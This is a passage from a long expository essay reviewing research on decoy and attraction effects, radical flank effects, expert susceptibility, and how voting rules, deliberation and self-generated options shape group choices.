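Contrast could explain it, because a trip to the zoo sounds like very little after a request for two years of work. Cialdini and colleagues thought instead that people see the smaller request as a concession and feel they should make one in return. In one of their experiments, the technique stopped working when a different person made the smaller request. That supports their explanation, since the contrast between the two requests was the same whoever made them.

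The success of the door-in-the-face technique is poor evidence that radicals help moderates. A radical flank usually involves two different groups, neither of which has conceded anything, and someone who reads about them in a newspaper hasn't refused a request. The technique is more relevant to a single group that loses a vote on the strict pollution rule and comes back a year later to ask for the medium one.

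### The Overton window

Joseph Overton of the Mackinac Center, an American think tank, argued that politicians can safely support only a limited range of policies at any one time. People now call this range the Overton window. Activists often claim that voicing an extreme proposal shifts the window and makes a nearby proposal acceptable. In The New European's *Just Stop Oil*, a local organiser argued that the group had annoyed everyone but made it easier for councils to talk about climate. A Big Issue article on the M25 study likewise describes the flank effect as extreme groups shifting "the political centre".

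The claim depends on at least five premises.

1. People hear about the extreme proposal.
2. The nearby proposal then seems less extreme to them.
3. They become more willing to accept it, rather than just describing it differently.
4. This gain is larger than any support the cause loses because people dislike the extreme proposal or its supporters.
5. The change lasts long enough for politicians to notice it and act.

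Radical groups can get attention. After the M25 campaign, 92 percent of people surveyed said they had heard of Just Stop Oil. The experiments by Simpson and colleagues also support the idea that a moderate group can seem less extreme next to a radical one.

The evidence that radicals make people more willing to accept a policy is much weaker. In the M25 survey, average support for climate policies rose, which Social Change Lab attributes largely to COP27. Support rose slightly less among people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown more, though that link was not statistically significant. The German participants' support for the activists' demands didn't change, and the French participants' support for climate policies fell. Radicals may therefore increase support for a moderate group without increasing support for its policies.

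These studies tested extreme protests rather than extreme proposals. A think tank that calmly published a plan to ban cars might do better, because it would not anger people by blocking roads. The closest case in the experiments by Simpson and colleagues was the group with radical aims and peaceful tactics, but radical aims did not significantly increase support for the other group. Research on compromise effects varies the options themselves, but it mostly uses products, and participants could choose the extreme option.

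Researchers could test the claim directly by asking two groups of residents about the medium pollution rule, after only one group had read about a proposed ban on cars. Neither group would read about a protest. Researchers could ask both groups again several months later. They should also ask whether residents would vote against a politician who supported the medium rule, because a policy can enter the Overton window without gaining supporters if its opponents come to dislike it less.

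### On the ballot or in the news

An extreme option on a ballot can take votes from a moderate one. Suppose 60 of 100 residents prefer the medium pollution rule to the light one, and 25 of those 60 like the strict rule best. If all three rules are on the ballot and the one with the most votes wins, the light rule wins with 40 votes to the medium rule's 35. A compromise effect would have to move three people from light to medium for the medium rule to win, 38 to 37. If the strict rule appears only in the news, all 60 can vote for the medium rule, and it wins even without a contrast effect.

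But an extreme group in the news can hurt moderates in a way that an extreme option on a ballot usually can't. Residents can judge the strict rule on a ballot by its cost and how many deaths it would prevent. They judge a group that blocks roads partly by its behaviour, and they may blame the marchers for that behaviour too. Simpson and colleagues point out that a movement's opponents can encourage this by persuading the public that the radicals and moderates are one group. Residents would then see the marchers as part of the extreme option instead of an alternative to it.

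## Whether decoy effects survive realistic options and expert choosers

Most experiments that produced an attraction effect described the options in numbers, as in "a 40 percent chance of saving 25 people". Outside experiments, people more often see, taste or remember their options, and some make such choices for a living. In 2014, two research teams reported that the effect usually disappears when the options are more realistic.

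*The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reports 19 experiments in which people could see, taste or recognise at least one feature of the options. In one, people chose between an apple and an orange, and some could also choose a mouldy orange. In another, people tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid, and adding a half-strength grape version reduced the share choosing normal grape from 53 to 39 percent. None of the 19 decoys produced a significant attraction effect. The target's share fell in 14 of the experiments, which the researchers call a repulsion effect, though only one of the 14 falls was clearly significant.

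These figures count the target's share of all choices, which is a strict test because the decoy can take supporters from the target. In an experiment with photographs of hotel rooms, 13 percent chose the supposed decoy. The target's share of all choices fell from 70 to 67 percent, but its relative share, which excludes people who chose the decoy, rose to 77 percent. The target's relative share still fell in about 12 of the 19 experiments, so the choice of measure doesn't explain why the effect was missing.

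The same researchers then kept the options constant and changed only how they presented them. In two experiments, 507 and 791 participants chose between a safe bet and a long shot with a larger prize, and the decoy was a worse version of the long shot. Everyone saw the prize in dollars, but some saw the chance of winning as a percentage and others saw it as the shaded part of a wheel.

| Bets and format | Chose the long shot, no decoy | Chose the long shot, with decoy |
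|---|---|---|
| Prizes of about $200 and $500, percentages | 14% | 28% |
| The same bets, wheels | 24% | 26% |
| Prizes of $12 and $33, percentages | 21% | 37% |
| The same bets, wheels | 34% | 35% |

On average, people read the wheels accurately. In a third experiment, 511 picnickers saw similar wheels, and their average estimates were 71 percent for a 73 percent chance and 28 percent for a 28 percent chance. Half of them made their estimates before choosing, so they had numbers in mind, but the decoy still had no effect.

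The two formats gave almost the same results when the decoy was present. Without the decoy, fewer people chose the long shot when they read percentages than when they saw the wheels. The decoy may therefore have offset a reluctance that the percentages created, rather than making the long shot more appealing than it was with the wheels.

Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, tried 91 times to produce the effect and succeeded 11 times. Kato, Hashimoto and Hoshino (2024), in *Empirical Validation of the Attraction Effect Using Randomized Field Experiments*, report that the success rate was 24 percent for the 37 sets of options described only in numbers and 4 percent for the 54 that used words or pictures. Those rates work out to nine and two successes, respectively. If decoys had no effect, we would expect about one significant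 result in the predicted direction in each group by chance. The effect therefore seems real for numerical options, but most attempts with those options still failed.

### The reply from the effect's discoverers

Huber, Payne and Puto, who had reported the effect in 1982, replied in 2014 that researchers should not expect to find it in studies that break certain conditions. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025) lists four such problems. People may already strongly prefer one of the two main options, fail to notice that the decoy is worse, disagree about which features matter, or strongly like or dislike the decoy. Simonson also replied that the failed tests had broken known conditions, and suggested that a bad decoy can make the option it resembles less appealing.

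Some of the 19 experiments have these problems. One decoy was a supermarket's own orange juice, which cost 20 cents less than the branded target, so a thrifty shopper could reasonably prefer it. Another was a bottled water called "Duck Fart", which may have put people off the other spring water.

But the reply doesn't explain the results for the bets, where the decoy worked when people saw percentages but not when they saw wheels. People could see that the decoy was worse in both formats, and few chose it. Those who saw percentages were also no closer to indifference. Without a decoy, only 14 or 21 percent of them chose the long shot, compared with 24 or 34 percent of those who saw wheels.

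The reply also narrows the original claim. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) point out that research on the effect has studied only people who are nearly indifferent between the main options. If the effect depends on near-indifference, it may matter little in choices where most people already have a firm view.

### Pictures that show amounts

The division between numbers and pictures was too simple. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, distinguished pictures that show an amount, such as the size of a bottle, from pictures that show a difference in kind, such as colour. People can see that one bottle is twice as big as another, but they can't compare green and red by amount in this way.

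In the first experiment, 1,456 people chose between photographs of a large, expensive bottle of olive oil and a small, cheap one. The decoy was the same size and price as one of these bottles, the target, but only partly full. The next table shows each target's relative share. The comparison group had no decoy in the olive oil, scarf, logo and sign experiments, and a decoy for the rival option in the others.

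| Options | What the pictures showed | Comparison group | With the target's decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bottle of olive oil | Amount | 43% | 70% |
| Small bottle of olive oil | Amount | 58% | 80% |
| Seats at a debate | Distance from each speaker | 40% | 58% |
| Games of chance | Area | 32% | 42% |
| Photo printers | Size and sharpness | 28% | 57% |
| Scarves | Pattern and colour | 65% | 55% |
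| Logos | Typeface and letter spacing | 55% | 46% |
| Arrow signs | Colour and shape | 40% | 32% |

The olive oil results also violate regularity. The researchers left out 24 people who chose a decoy. Even if all 24 had seen the large decoy, the large bottle would still have had about 67 percent of choices in that group, compared with 43 percent among people who saw no decoy.

The decoy harmed its target when the pictures showed differences in kind. Brendl and colleagues speculate that people see two blue shirts, for example, as two of the same thing, so a flaw in one lowers their opinion of the other. Confusion about which option was worse can't explain the results for logos and signs, because fewer than 2 percent of people who saw a decoy chose it. Confusion was a serious problem with the scarves, where about 40 percent of people preferred the decoy when asked to compare it directly with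 the target. The researchers excluded these people from the analysis.

These results don't explain why the betting wheels failed to produce a decoy effect, since a shaded area is also an amount. The games of chance were similar but showed the prize as an area too, so perhaps people find it hard to combine a picture with a number. However, the effect remained when Brendl and colleagues added price tags to the oil bottles.

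### Does the decoy look worse than only one option?

Trendl, Stewart and Mullett (2021) tried to meet all the conditions in the 2014 reply by using films. Each decoy was rated at least three points below both other films on a seven-point scale. It shared genres with the target, which had no genre in common with the competitor. People chose the decoy in only 4.3 percent of trials, but it had no effect on their choices between the other two films.

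*The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, by researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur, offers an explanation. The bad film was clearly worse than both other films, not just the target. It was similar to the target because they shared a genre, but it was no more inferior to the target than to the competitor. On this view, the films were closer to the hurricane experiment's control condition, where one plan was worse than both A and B.

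The researchers tested the idea by asking students to pick the largest rectangle, or the star-like shape that would need the least sand to fill it out into a square. The students first compared the shapes in pairs. With stars, they were 18 percentage points more accurate when comparing the decoy with the target than with the competitor. With rectangles, the gap was only 8.5 points.

When other students saw three shapes at once, the target's relative share was 53.7 percent for stars, a small but reliable attraction effect, and 50 percent for rectangles. This supports the explanation, but not decisively. The rectangle decoys were also easier to compare with the target, so we might expect them to have had some effect. The researchers think the effect disappeared because they arranged the three rectangles in a triangle, which makes some pairs harder to compare than a row does. Questions about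 area also have a right answer, so a mistake about rectangles may have a different cause from a change of mind about films.

If the explanation is correct, the effect depends on people comparing options one feature at a time. Someone who judges each film as a whole and likes two of them equally will find a bad third film equally inferior to both. Researchers could test this by showing people pairs of films beforehand and keeping only the decoys that look worse than one of the other films but not both. The Kanpur researchers leave that test to future work.

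### Spending real money

Kato and colleagues describe their study as the first randomized field experiment on the attraction effect. They used pixivFANBOX, a Japanese website where fans pay monthly to support artists and other creators. A creator might offer one plan for 300 yen and a better one for 500. The decoy would be a plan for 1,000 yen with the same rewards as the 500-yen plan.

The researchers emailed 7,584 randomly chosen creators, suggesting that they add a decoy plan. Another 994 received no email. Only 4.4 percent of the emailed creators added a decoy, compared with 0.9 percent of the others. The estimated effect of a decoy on sales narrowly missed statistical significance overall (p = 0.054). It was significant only for creators whose earlier sales were in the middle half.

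The size of the estimates is a bigger problem. The paper reports a 5.7 percent rise in sales for the middle group, but its figure of 5.75 is a change in the logarithm of sales, which, taken literally, would mean a decoy multiplied sales by more than 300. The overall estimate implies that creators who received the email sold about 20 percent more than the others, though the email led only three or four in a hundred to add a decoy. So few extra decoys are unlikely to have produced such a large difference. Chance may explain it, or the email may have helped in other ways, for instance by reminding creators to promote their pages.

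Sales rose because more people subscribed, not because subscribers paid more on average. An attraction effect should move people from the 300-yen plan to the 500-yen one. There was some sign of this shift among creators in the middle half, where the average payment for the two original plans rose, but not across all creators. A 1,000-yen plan is also not clearly worse for a fan who wants to give the artist more money.

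### Practice and time

People might learn to ignore a decoy if they meet it often enough. Colman, Pulford and Crombie (2024), in *Persistence or decay of strategic asymmetric dominance in repeated dyadic games?*, tested this with 60 pairs of students, who played three games for 50 rounds each. In every round, both players chose at the same time, and their payoffs depended on both choices. Half the pairs had only a target and a competitor. The other half also had a decoy that paid less than the target whatever the other player did, but not always less than the competitor.

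| Game | Relative share of the target, no decoy | With decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 18% | 39% |
| Game 2 | 39% | 53% |
| Game 3 | 50% | 56% |

The difference was significant in the first two games, and it shrank over the 50 rounds only in Game 1. Average payoffs in Game 1 were also lower with the decoy, at about £48 compared with £72 without it. However, only five lottery winners received any money, and their payment was based on a different game.

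In a game like this, a decoy can give a player a good reason to change their choice. When both players chose the target, neither could gain by switching alone, so a player who expects the decoy to draw the other player towards the target may do best by choosing it too. An official who picks a rescue plan alone has no such reason, so the results don't show that a decoy would still influence the official after 50 similar decisions.

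Experiments on individual choices suggest that the decoy effect often fades. Colman and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment in which people repeatedly tried to choose the best rafting boat. The effect weakened with practice, but in a more complex version it weakened only when people also received expert feedback. In a later experiment, Crosetto and Gaudeul gave people 20 seconds to find the cheapest fuel from offers such as 1.6 litres for €2.11, and let them change their answers until time ran out. The decoy influenced people in the first few seconds, but its effect had largely disappeared by the end.

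Practice and extra time may help less with a choice between rescue plans A and B than with choices about boats and fuel, which have a best answer that people can learn or calculate.

### Moral philosophers

Philosophers often test a moral theory by asking whether it gives the intuitively right answer in an imagined case. If irrelevant details change people's intuitions, those intuitions are weaker evidence for or against a theory. A common reply, called the expertise defence, is that most experiments on this effect tested people with no philosophical training. Professional philosophers might be better at ignoring irrelevant details, as chess masters are better than beginners at judging a position.

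In *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options*, Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer (2020) added options, as Unger had proposed, to the case in which pushing a heavy person would stop a train. Most philosophers and most lay people consider pushing wrong, but both groups rated it more favourably when the extra options were present. The philosophers were no less susceptible to this effect than the lay people.

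This is stronger evidence of a change of mind than Wiegmann and Meyer's earlier experiments provided, because participants gave pushing a rating instead of choosing one option from a list.

*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2022) tested moral philosophers and lay people for five biases, including a decoy effect. Each participant rated how much they agreed with a moral claim about each of five scenarios. Across all five, irrelevant changes to the scenarios influenced both groups, and the difference between the groups was not significant.

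The evidence for the decoy scenario alone is weak. Among philosophers, it passed only a one-sided test, which checks only for a difference in the predicted direction and so requires less evidence than the usual two-sided test. This is reasonable when researchers have predicted the direction, but the team did not adjust for testing five scenarios. If none of the five changes had any effect, there would still be a 23 percent chance that at least one would pass such a test. The decoy scenario passed only the one-sided test among lay people too, so the result doesn't show that training helped philosophers resist the decoy.

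Philosophers did better in a scenario about diverting a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. Lay people's ratings depended on whether the claim they rated mentioned the five who would be saved or the one who would be killed, but philosophers' ratings did not change significantly. Wiegmann later said that the lay result would not be significant after correcting for multiple tests. Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that proponents of the expertise defence can claim at most that philosophers are less prone to particular biases, which researchers would have to establish one bias at a time.

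The defence could still be right about philosophical work. A philosopher who spends months comparing versions of a trolley problem has more opportunity to notice that an option is irrelevant than one who rates a scenario in an online study. But the original defence was about immediate intuitions, and a philosopher who needs months of comparison to correct an immediate intuition can't treat that intuition as expert evidence.

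### Physicians

Physicians are a useful comparison because they regularly choose between options for other people. In a 1995 study by Donald Redelmeier and Eldar Shafir, family doctors were less likely to prescribe a drug when two were available than when only one was. The doctors seem to have put off the decision because it was hard to choose between the drugs. Neither drug was a decoy, so this was not an attraction effect, but it still violates regularity because adding an option increased the share of doctors who prescribed nothing.

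Janet Schwartz and Gretchen Chapman tested the attraction effect in physicians in 1999. Physicians who read descriptions of patients were more likely to choose a drug when the list also included a similar but inferior one. Medical training therefore doesn't make people immune to decoys, at least in written cases. The patients were hypothetical, so the results don't show how often decoys affect real prescriptions.

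### What this means for moral options

Attraction effects are strongest when options differ in amounts, people agree on which option is worse, and they have no firm preference between the other two. A list of rescue plans with the odds and number of lives for each can meet all three conditions, but a choice between keeping a promise to a friend and helping a stranger usually meets none.

Many moral differences, such as those in consent, loyalty or a prisoner's motive, are differences in kind rather than amount. In such cases, a decoy might even harm its target. If a council is choosing between a hospice and a youth centre, for example, a proposal for a second, badly run hospice might make members more suspicious of the first. No experiment has tested this, and Hao and Lewis found attraction effects in some ethical scenarios with non-numerical features, so we can't assume that decoys will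 always backfire.

People also disagree about which moral option is worse, as they did about the prisoners' motives. Some may reject an option outright because it breaks a rule they regard as absolute. To them, a plan that requires lying is worse than every honest plan, so including it doesn't make one honest plan look better than another.

A firm moral view protects less against other kinds of added option than against decoys. Most philosophers think it is wrong to push the heavy person, yet they still rated pushing higher when given extra ways of stopping the train. The failure of many decoys therefore doesn't show that moral verdicts are independent of the options offered.

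The way officials present a moral choice can also make a decoy more likely to work. Suppose the council's staff score the hospice and the youth centre out of 100 for "need" and "fairness". The two proposals then resemble the products in the early experiments, and a third proposal that matches the hospice on need but scores lower on fairness is obviously worse than the hospice. Members who would have argued about what fairness requires may compare the scores instead.

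## Groups choosing from a list: discussion, accountability and voting rules

Committees, councils and juries make many of the decisions that affect other people's welfare. Discussion could protect them from a decoy, because only one member needs to point out that it is irrelevant. But members also have to give each other reasons, and a decoy provides one that is easy to state.

### Choosing for an audience

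*Context effects on group-based employee selection decisions* (2006), by Slaughter, Bagger and Li, tested individuals and groups who chose among job applicants. A decoy applicant influenced both, so group discussion did not remove the effect. The effect appeared only when participants knew they would have to justify how they had reached their decision.

Simonson had offered an explanation in 1989. Suppose an official must defend choosing rescue plan A over plan B to people whose values the official doesn't know. Arguing that better odds matter more than a larger number of lives may convince some of them and offend others. The official can also argue that A is better than a third plan, C. That is true whatever they value, though it doesn't show that A is better than B.

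To test this, he told some students that their classmates would see their choices, with names attached, and might ask them to justify those choices. He promised the others confidentiality. A car or beer had a larger share when the decoy was worse than it than when the decoy was worse than its rival. The difference averaged about 24 percentage points among students promised confidentiality and about 41 points among those who expected to justify themselves. Another 100 students predicted how a class would react to each choice. They thought an option would be easier to justify and less likely to attract criticism when a decoy worse than it was present.

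They also expected less criticism of middle options, but didn't think these were easier to justify. This may be why expecting an audience strengthened the compromise effect in Simonson's pilot study but not significantly in the main study.

The reason a decoy gives for choosing the target is less useful to someone who can guess what the audience wants. Students who expected an audience were hardly more likely than the others to choose the cheaper beer when it was the target (44 versus 42 percent). Simonson thinks they assumed their classmates would approve of better beer. An official who knows that the public cares most about the number of lives saved could likewise ignore the decoy and defend plan B.

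### Thinking about regret

In 2013, Terry Connolly, Jochen Reb and Edgar Kausel compared the need to satisfy other people with the need to satisfy oneself. In their larger experiment, 242 business students chose a job for themselves or recommended a candidate to manage a factory. Some read that they would have to explain their decision in an essay that a graduate student would evaluate. Others read that they might later regret their choice. Each of the two main options was the target for about half the students, so without a decoy effect we would expect about 50 percent to choose the target.

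| Instructions | Chose the target | Wrote afterwards that the decoy was worse than the target |
|---|---|---|
| No extra instructions | 68% | 15% |
| Expect to explain the choice | 76% | 38% |
| Think about possible regret | 41% | 14% |

Thinking about regret removed the decoy effect. Expecting to explain the choice did not remove it, though the rise from 68 to 76 percent could be due to chance. An earlier experiment with 62 students also found a weaker effect when they thought about regret.

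The researchers conclude that "I picked a winner" satisfies an audience but not a person examining their own reasons. Of the 53 students who wrote that the decoy was worse than the target, 52 had chosen the target. However, the students wrote their explanations after choosing, so some may have thought of this argument only when they had to explain their choice.

The argument also can't explain the whole difference. If nearly everyone who mentioned it chose the target, the table's figures mean that about 62 percent of the remaining students in the first two groups also chose the target, compared with about a third in the regret group. Thinking about regret must therefore have affected students who never mentioned the decoy's inferiority. It may have made them think harder, since they reported trying harder than students given no extra instructions.

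These students decided alone, so a chair who asks a committee to imagine regretting its decision might not get the same result. Connolly and Reb, in *Regret aversion in reason-based choice*, found that the method works better against some effects that depend on people looking for reasons than against others.

Discussion could make a decoy more powerful. Members who can't agree about A and B can all agree that A is better than the decoy, C, and this may feel like progress. A member who wants A could even propose C to get this effect. People seem to understand the tactic. In *The decoy effect as a covert influence tactic* (2011), by Slaughter, Kausel and Quiñones, participants' explanations showed a fairly strong recognition that adding an option worse than a particular existing one can influence someone else's choice.

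### When the verdict changes but nobody's ranking does

Adding an option can change a group's decision even if every member ignores decoys, because similar options can split the vote under some voting rules. Suppose 100 residents vote on whether to fund a hospice or a youth centre, and the hospice wins by 55 to 45. Someone then proposes a second, similar hospice on another site. If 30 of the hospice's supporters vote for the first site and 25 for the second, the youth centre wins with 45 votes, even though all 55 still prefer either hospice to the youth centre.

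This is vote splitting. It happens under plurality voting, where each person votes for one option and the one with the most votes wins. Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, recalls using it at 12. He was running for class treasurer against Michelle, so he nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11.

A similar option can also help the one it resembles. Under the Borda rule, each voter ranks all the options and gives each one a point for every option ranked below it. With three options, a voter's first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the third gets none.

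Suppose a committee of five uses this rule. Three members prefer the hospice and two prefer the youth centre, so the hospice wins by three points to two. A member then adds a version of the youth centre with shorter opening hours, which everyone thinks is worse than the original.

| Option | Points from three members who rank hospice, youth centre, shorter hours | Points from two members who rank youth centre, shorter hours, hospice | Total |
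|---|---|---|---|
| Hospice | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Youth centre | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Youth centre, shorter hours | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The youth centre now wins because each of its two supporters puts it two points ahead of the hospice, while each of the hospice's three supporters still puts the hospice one point ahead. The result looks like an attraction effect, with the shorter-hours version as the decoy, but nobody has changed their mind about whether the hospice or the youth centre is better.

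### Is the Borda rule making a mistake?

In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin (2024) argues that the position of a third option in a person's ranking can indicate how strongly they prefer one option to another. If a member ranks something between the youth centre and the hospice, their preference between the two is probably stronger than if they had ranked them next to each other. For three values drawn at random between 0 and 1, the highest and lowest differ by 1/2 on average, while neighbouring values differ by 1/4.

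He therefore proposes a weaker independence condition, under which the group's ranking of two options may depend only on how each person ranks those two and how many other options each person places between them. He proves that only the Borda rule satisfies this condition together with several less controversial ones.

The inference about strength of preference assumes that an outside observer cannot tell the options apart in advance. That is reasonable when a group adopts a voting rule before knowing what it will be used for, but much less so here, because the committee knows the third option is just the youth centre with shorter hours. The two members rank it next to the original because the two options are so similar, so their ranking is not evidence of how much they dislike the hospice.

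Maskin says his condition still prevents spoilers, which he defines as options that some voters rank first and that change which of two others wins. Nobody ranks the shorter-hours version first, so his condition allows it to change the result.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Arrow proved that, with at least three options, no procedure for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all four of these requirements:

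1. It produces a ranking whatever the members' own rankings are.
2. If every member prefers one option to another, the group does too.
3. No single member's preferences always decide the result.
4. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.

The fourth is Arrow's version of independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Borda rule violates it even when the list stays the same. Suppose the two supporters of the youth centre move the shorter-hours version from second place to last. The hospice then beats the youth centre by eight points to seven, though no member has changed their ranking of those two.

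This is closely related to adding an option. Maskin treats an unlisted option as one that everyone ranks last, because such an option doesn't affect how the others compare under these rules.

A group can meet the fourth requirement by holding a separate majority vote on each pair of options, but the results may not form a ranking. Suppose a third of a council ranks the hospice first, the youth centre second and a library third. Another third ranks them youth centre, library, hospice, and the rest rank them library, hospice, youth centre. Two-thirds then prefer the hospice to the youth centre, two-thirds prefer the youth centre to the library, and two-thirds prefer the library to the hospice. Each option loses to another, so none can be ranked first.

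The chair could then determine the winner by choosing the order of the votes. If the council first votes between the hospice and the youth centre, the hospice wins but then loses to the library. If it first votes between the youth centre and the library, the youth centre wins but then loses to the hospice.

Any procedure that meets the first three requirements of Arrow's theorem will violate the fourth for some set of rankings. Those rankings may be rare, so the theorem doesn't imply that every group decision is arbitrary. Groups can also choose a rule that fails in less harmful ways.

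### Rules that resist near-copies

Tideman proposed a more modest requirement than Arrow's. The options in a group are clones if no voter ranks any other option between them or level with any of them. The two hospices are clones if every resident ranks them next to each other, even if residents disagree about which is better. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing a clone never changes whether any given option outside the group wins, or whether the winner comes from the group.

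Plurality and the Borda rule fail this test, but instant-runoff voting passes. Voters rank the options, and if none has a majority of first places, the option with the fewest is eliminated. Each of its votes then goes to that voter's next choice, and the process repeats until one option has a majority. In the hospice vote, the second site is eliminated, its 25 votes all go to the first site, and the hospice wins by 55 to 45 as before.

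Tideman's own rule, ranked pairs, compares every pair of options by majority vote. It accepts the results in order from the largest majority to the smallest, skipping any that contradict those already accepted. This gives a ranking even when the majorities form a cycle. Tideman showed that the rule was independent of clones in almost all cases, and Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule*, extended this to the remaining cases by adding a specific tie-breaking method.

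The next table shows which option wins after each near-copy is added to the list, assuming that all the youth centre's supporters in the first vote prefer the first hospice site to the second. The hospice wins both votes when there are only two options.

| Voting rule | Winner after adding a second hospice | Winner after adding a youth centre with shorter hours |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Youth centre | Hospice |
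| Borda | Hospice | Youth centre |
| Instant runoff | Hospice | Hospice |
| Ranked pairs | Hospice | Hospice |

A voting rule that satisfies independence of clones can still change its winner when an option that isn't a clone is added. Maskin gives an example that also works with the air-pollution rules. Suppose 40 residents rank the rules light, medium, strict, another 25 rank them medium, light, strict, and 35 rank them strict, medium, light. If only the light and medium rules are available, medium wins by 60 to 40. With all three, instant-runoff voting eliminates medium first, and light beats strict by 65 to 35. Adding the strict rule therefore makes the medium rule lose, but the two aren't clones, because 25 residents rank the light rule between them. Ranked pairs would choose the medium rule, because it beats each of the others in a direct vote.

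A voting rule also cannot correct a change in the members' own rankings. If adding a decoy leads two of the hospice's three supporters to prefer the youth centre, every rule in the table will count them as supporters of the youth centre.

### Does deliberation make rankings more orderly?

The residents' rankings of the pollution rules are "single-peaked". This means that if we place the rules on a line from light to strict, each resident has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. A ranking with the strict rule first, the light rule second and the medium rule last would not be single-peaked.

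If everyone's ranking fits the same line and the number of voters is odd, the favourite of the median voter, who has at most half the others on either side, beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. If the group always chooses the option that beats all the others, adding an option can change the winner only if the new one wins, as long as the longer list also has such an option. Rankings that fit the same line would therefore protect the group from irrelevant options. But the protection also depends on the voting rule, since instant-runoff voting chose the light rule even though all 100 rankings fitted the line.

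In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), List, Luskin and colleagues tested whether deliberation makes people's rankings of options more orderly. They used nine Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of citizens receives balanced information, spends a weekend discussing it in small groups and questions experts. Participants ranked the options before and after deliberating. The polls covered 13 issues, including electricity supply in Texas and the future of the British monarchy.

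For each issue, the researchers found the line that fitted the largest share of people's rankings and calculated that share. With three options and no ties, there is always a line that fits at least two-thirds of people's rankings, so a high share may not mean much by itself.

| Issues | Average change in the share of people who fitted the best line |
|---|---|
| Seven that had received little public attention | +14 points |
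| Three with moderate attention | +12 points |
| Three with a lot of attention | −1 point |
| All 13 | +10 points |

Preferences became more orderly, apparently because participants reached a shared view of what they disagreed about, such as how much extra to pay for cleaner electricity. Growing agreement doesn't explain the change, since agreement about the best option rose on only four of the 13 issues.

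The share whose rankings fitted a line rose by 15 points among participants who knew more at the end of the weekend and by 5 among those who knew less. List and colleagues take this as evidence that people were learning rather than just copying politicians' rankings. But the better-informed group may also have differed in other ways, such as interest in politics.

Deliberation also often changed which option won the pairwise majority votes, doing so on eight issues. But participants ranked the same options before and after, so the polls don't show whether deliberation would have made participants less sensitive to a change in the list.

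In one poll on Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, participants ranked three options: keeping the Queen as head of state, a president appointed by parliament, and a president elected by the people. Rankings came to fit a single line of options better among the better-informed participants and worse among the others, partly because the line that fitted the most people changed.

The referendum offered voters only the appointed president or the Queen, and they rejected the former. Someone who most wanted an elected president, but preferred the Queen to an appointed one, had to vote the same way as a committed monarchist. We therefore can't tell from the result whether most voters would have preferred an elected president to the Queen.

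## Having people write their own options first

People who start from someone else's list may never think of the options it leaves out, whereas Australians who wanted an elected president knew that the referendum did not offer one. One remedy is to ask people to write down their aims and possible actions before they see any list. In *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney argued that people usually work backwards, looking for options before they have thought about their values. Keeney (2021) recommends defining the decision, listing everything it should achieve, and only then creating options.

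Writing options first could help in two ways. In the hurricane case, an official who does this might think of borrowing boats from the next town so that both rescue plans can go ahead. The official might also become harder to sway, since someone who has already decided how to weigh better odds against a larger number of lives has less reason to be influenced by a decoy. These effects need separate evidence, because an official could think of the boats, learn that none are available, and still be swayed by the decoy.

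### Missing aims and missing options

In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students to list everything that mattered to them in choosing a business school or a summer internship. The students then saw a master list of about 30 aims, ticked the ones they considered relevant, and marked those that matched something they had already written.

| Decision | Students | Relevant aims they had written themselves | Relevant aims they recognised only on the master list |
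|---|---|---|---|
| Business school | 62 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Business school, executive students | 70 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Internship, after a week to think | 28 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

Many of the missing aims were important. The executive students ranked their top ten aims about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves, and 35 percent had not written down the aim they ranked first. The students choosing internships rated the aims they had missed at 6.8 out of 9 on average, compared with 7.4 for their own.

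A printed list can suggest aims as well as remind people of them. A student may tick "is challenging" because it sounds like something a good student would want. To check whether students were simply agreeing with everything on the list, the researchers added an aim that no student had mentioned, mentoring other employees, and the students rated it only 2.9. The low rating makes the other ratings more credible, but a plausible aim could still seem more important because it was on the list.

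Some prompts help people find more aims without a master list. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010), Bond and colleagues gave some people the names of broad categories of aims. They warned others that important aims were missing and challenged them to do better. Both methods produced more aims with no loss of quality.

Knowing their aims also helps people find options. *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (Siebert and Keeney, 2015) reports five studies of decisions that mattered personally to the participants, in which prompting people with aims led to more and better options. A council member who writes "reduce loneliness" before choosing between a hospice and a youth centre might think of paying for home visits.

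Organizations can have the same problem. The management researcher Paul Nutt studied decisions in which managers considered only whether to go ahead with a single option. Bond and colleagues also cite his 1998 finding that firms often use too few criteria and make better decisions when they use more. But firms that use more criteria may also have more time or better managers, so his finding doesn't prove that using more criteria would have improved the other firms' decisions.

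### How examples narrow later ideas

The main argument for having people write their own options before they see an official list is that seeing an example can cause fixation, in which people's later ideas stay close to the example. *Timing Matters* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Nicholas Kohn and Steven Smith in which people who saw others' ideas while brainstorming produced a narrower range of ideas. Bernard Nijstad and Wolfgang Stroebe add that an example at the wrong moment can interrupt a train of thought, so that people lose ideas they would otherwise have had.

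Qin and colleagues also cite research in which early or repeated exposure to examples made people more creative. The evidence on fixation therefore supports delaying an outside list more than withholding one.

The first person to speak in a meeting provides an example for everyone else. In 1971, André Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven described a group method that avoids this by having members write ideas in silence before sharing and discussing them. A junior member can then write down an option before hearing which one the chair prefers.

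### Does writing first weaken a decoy?

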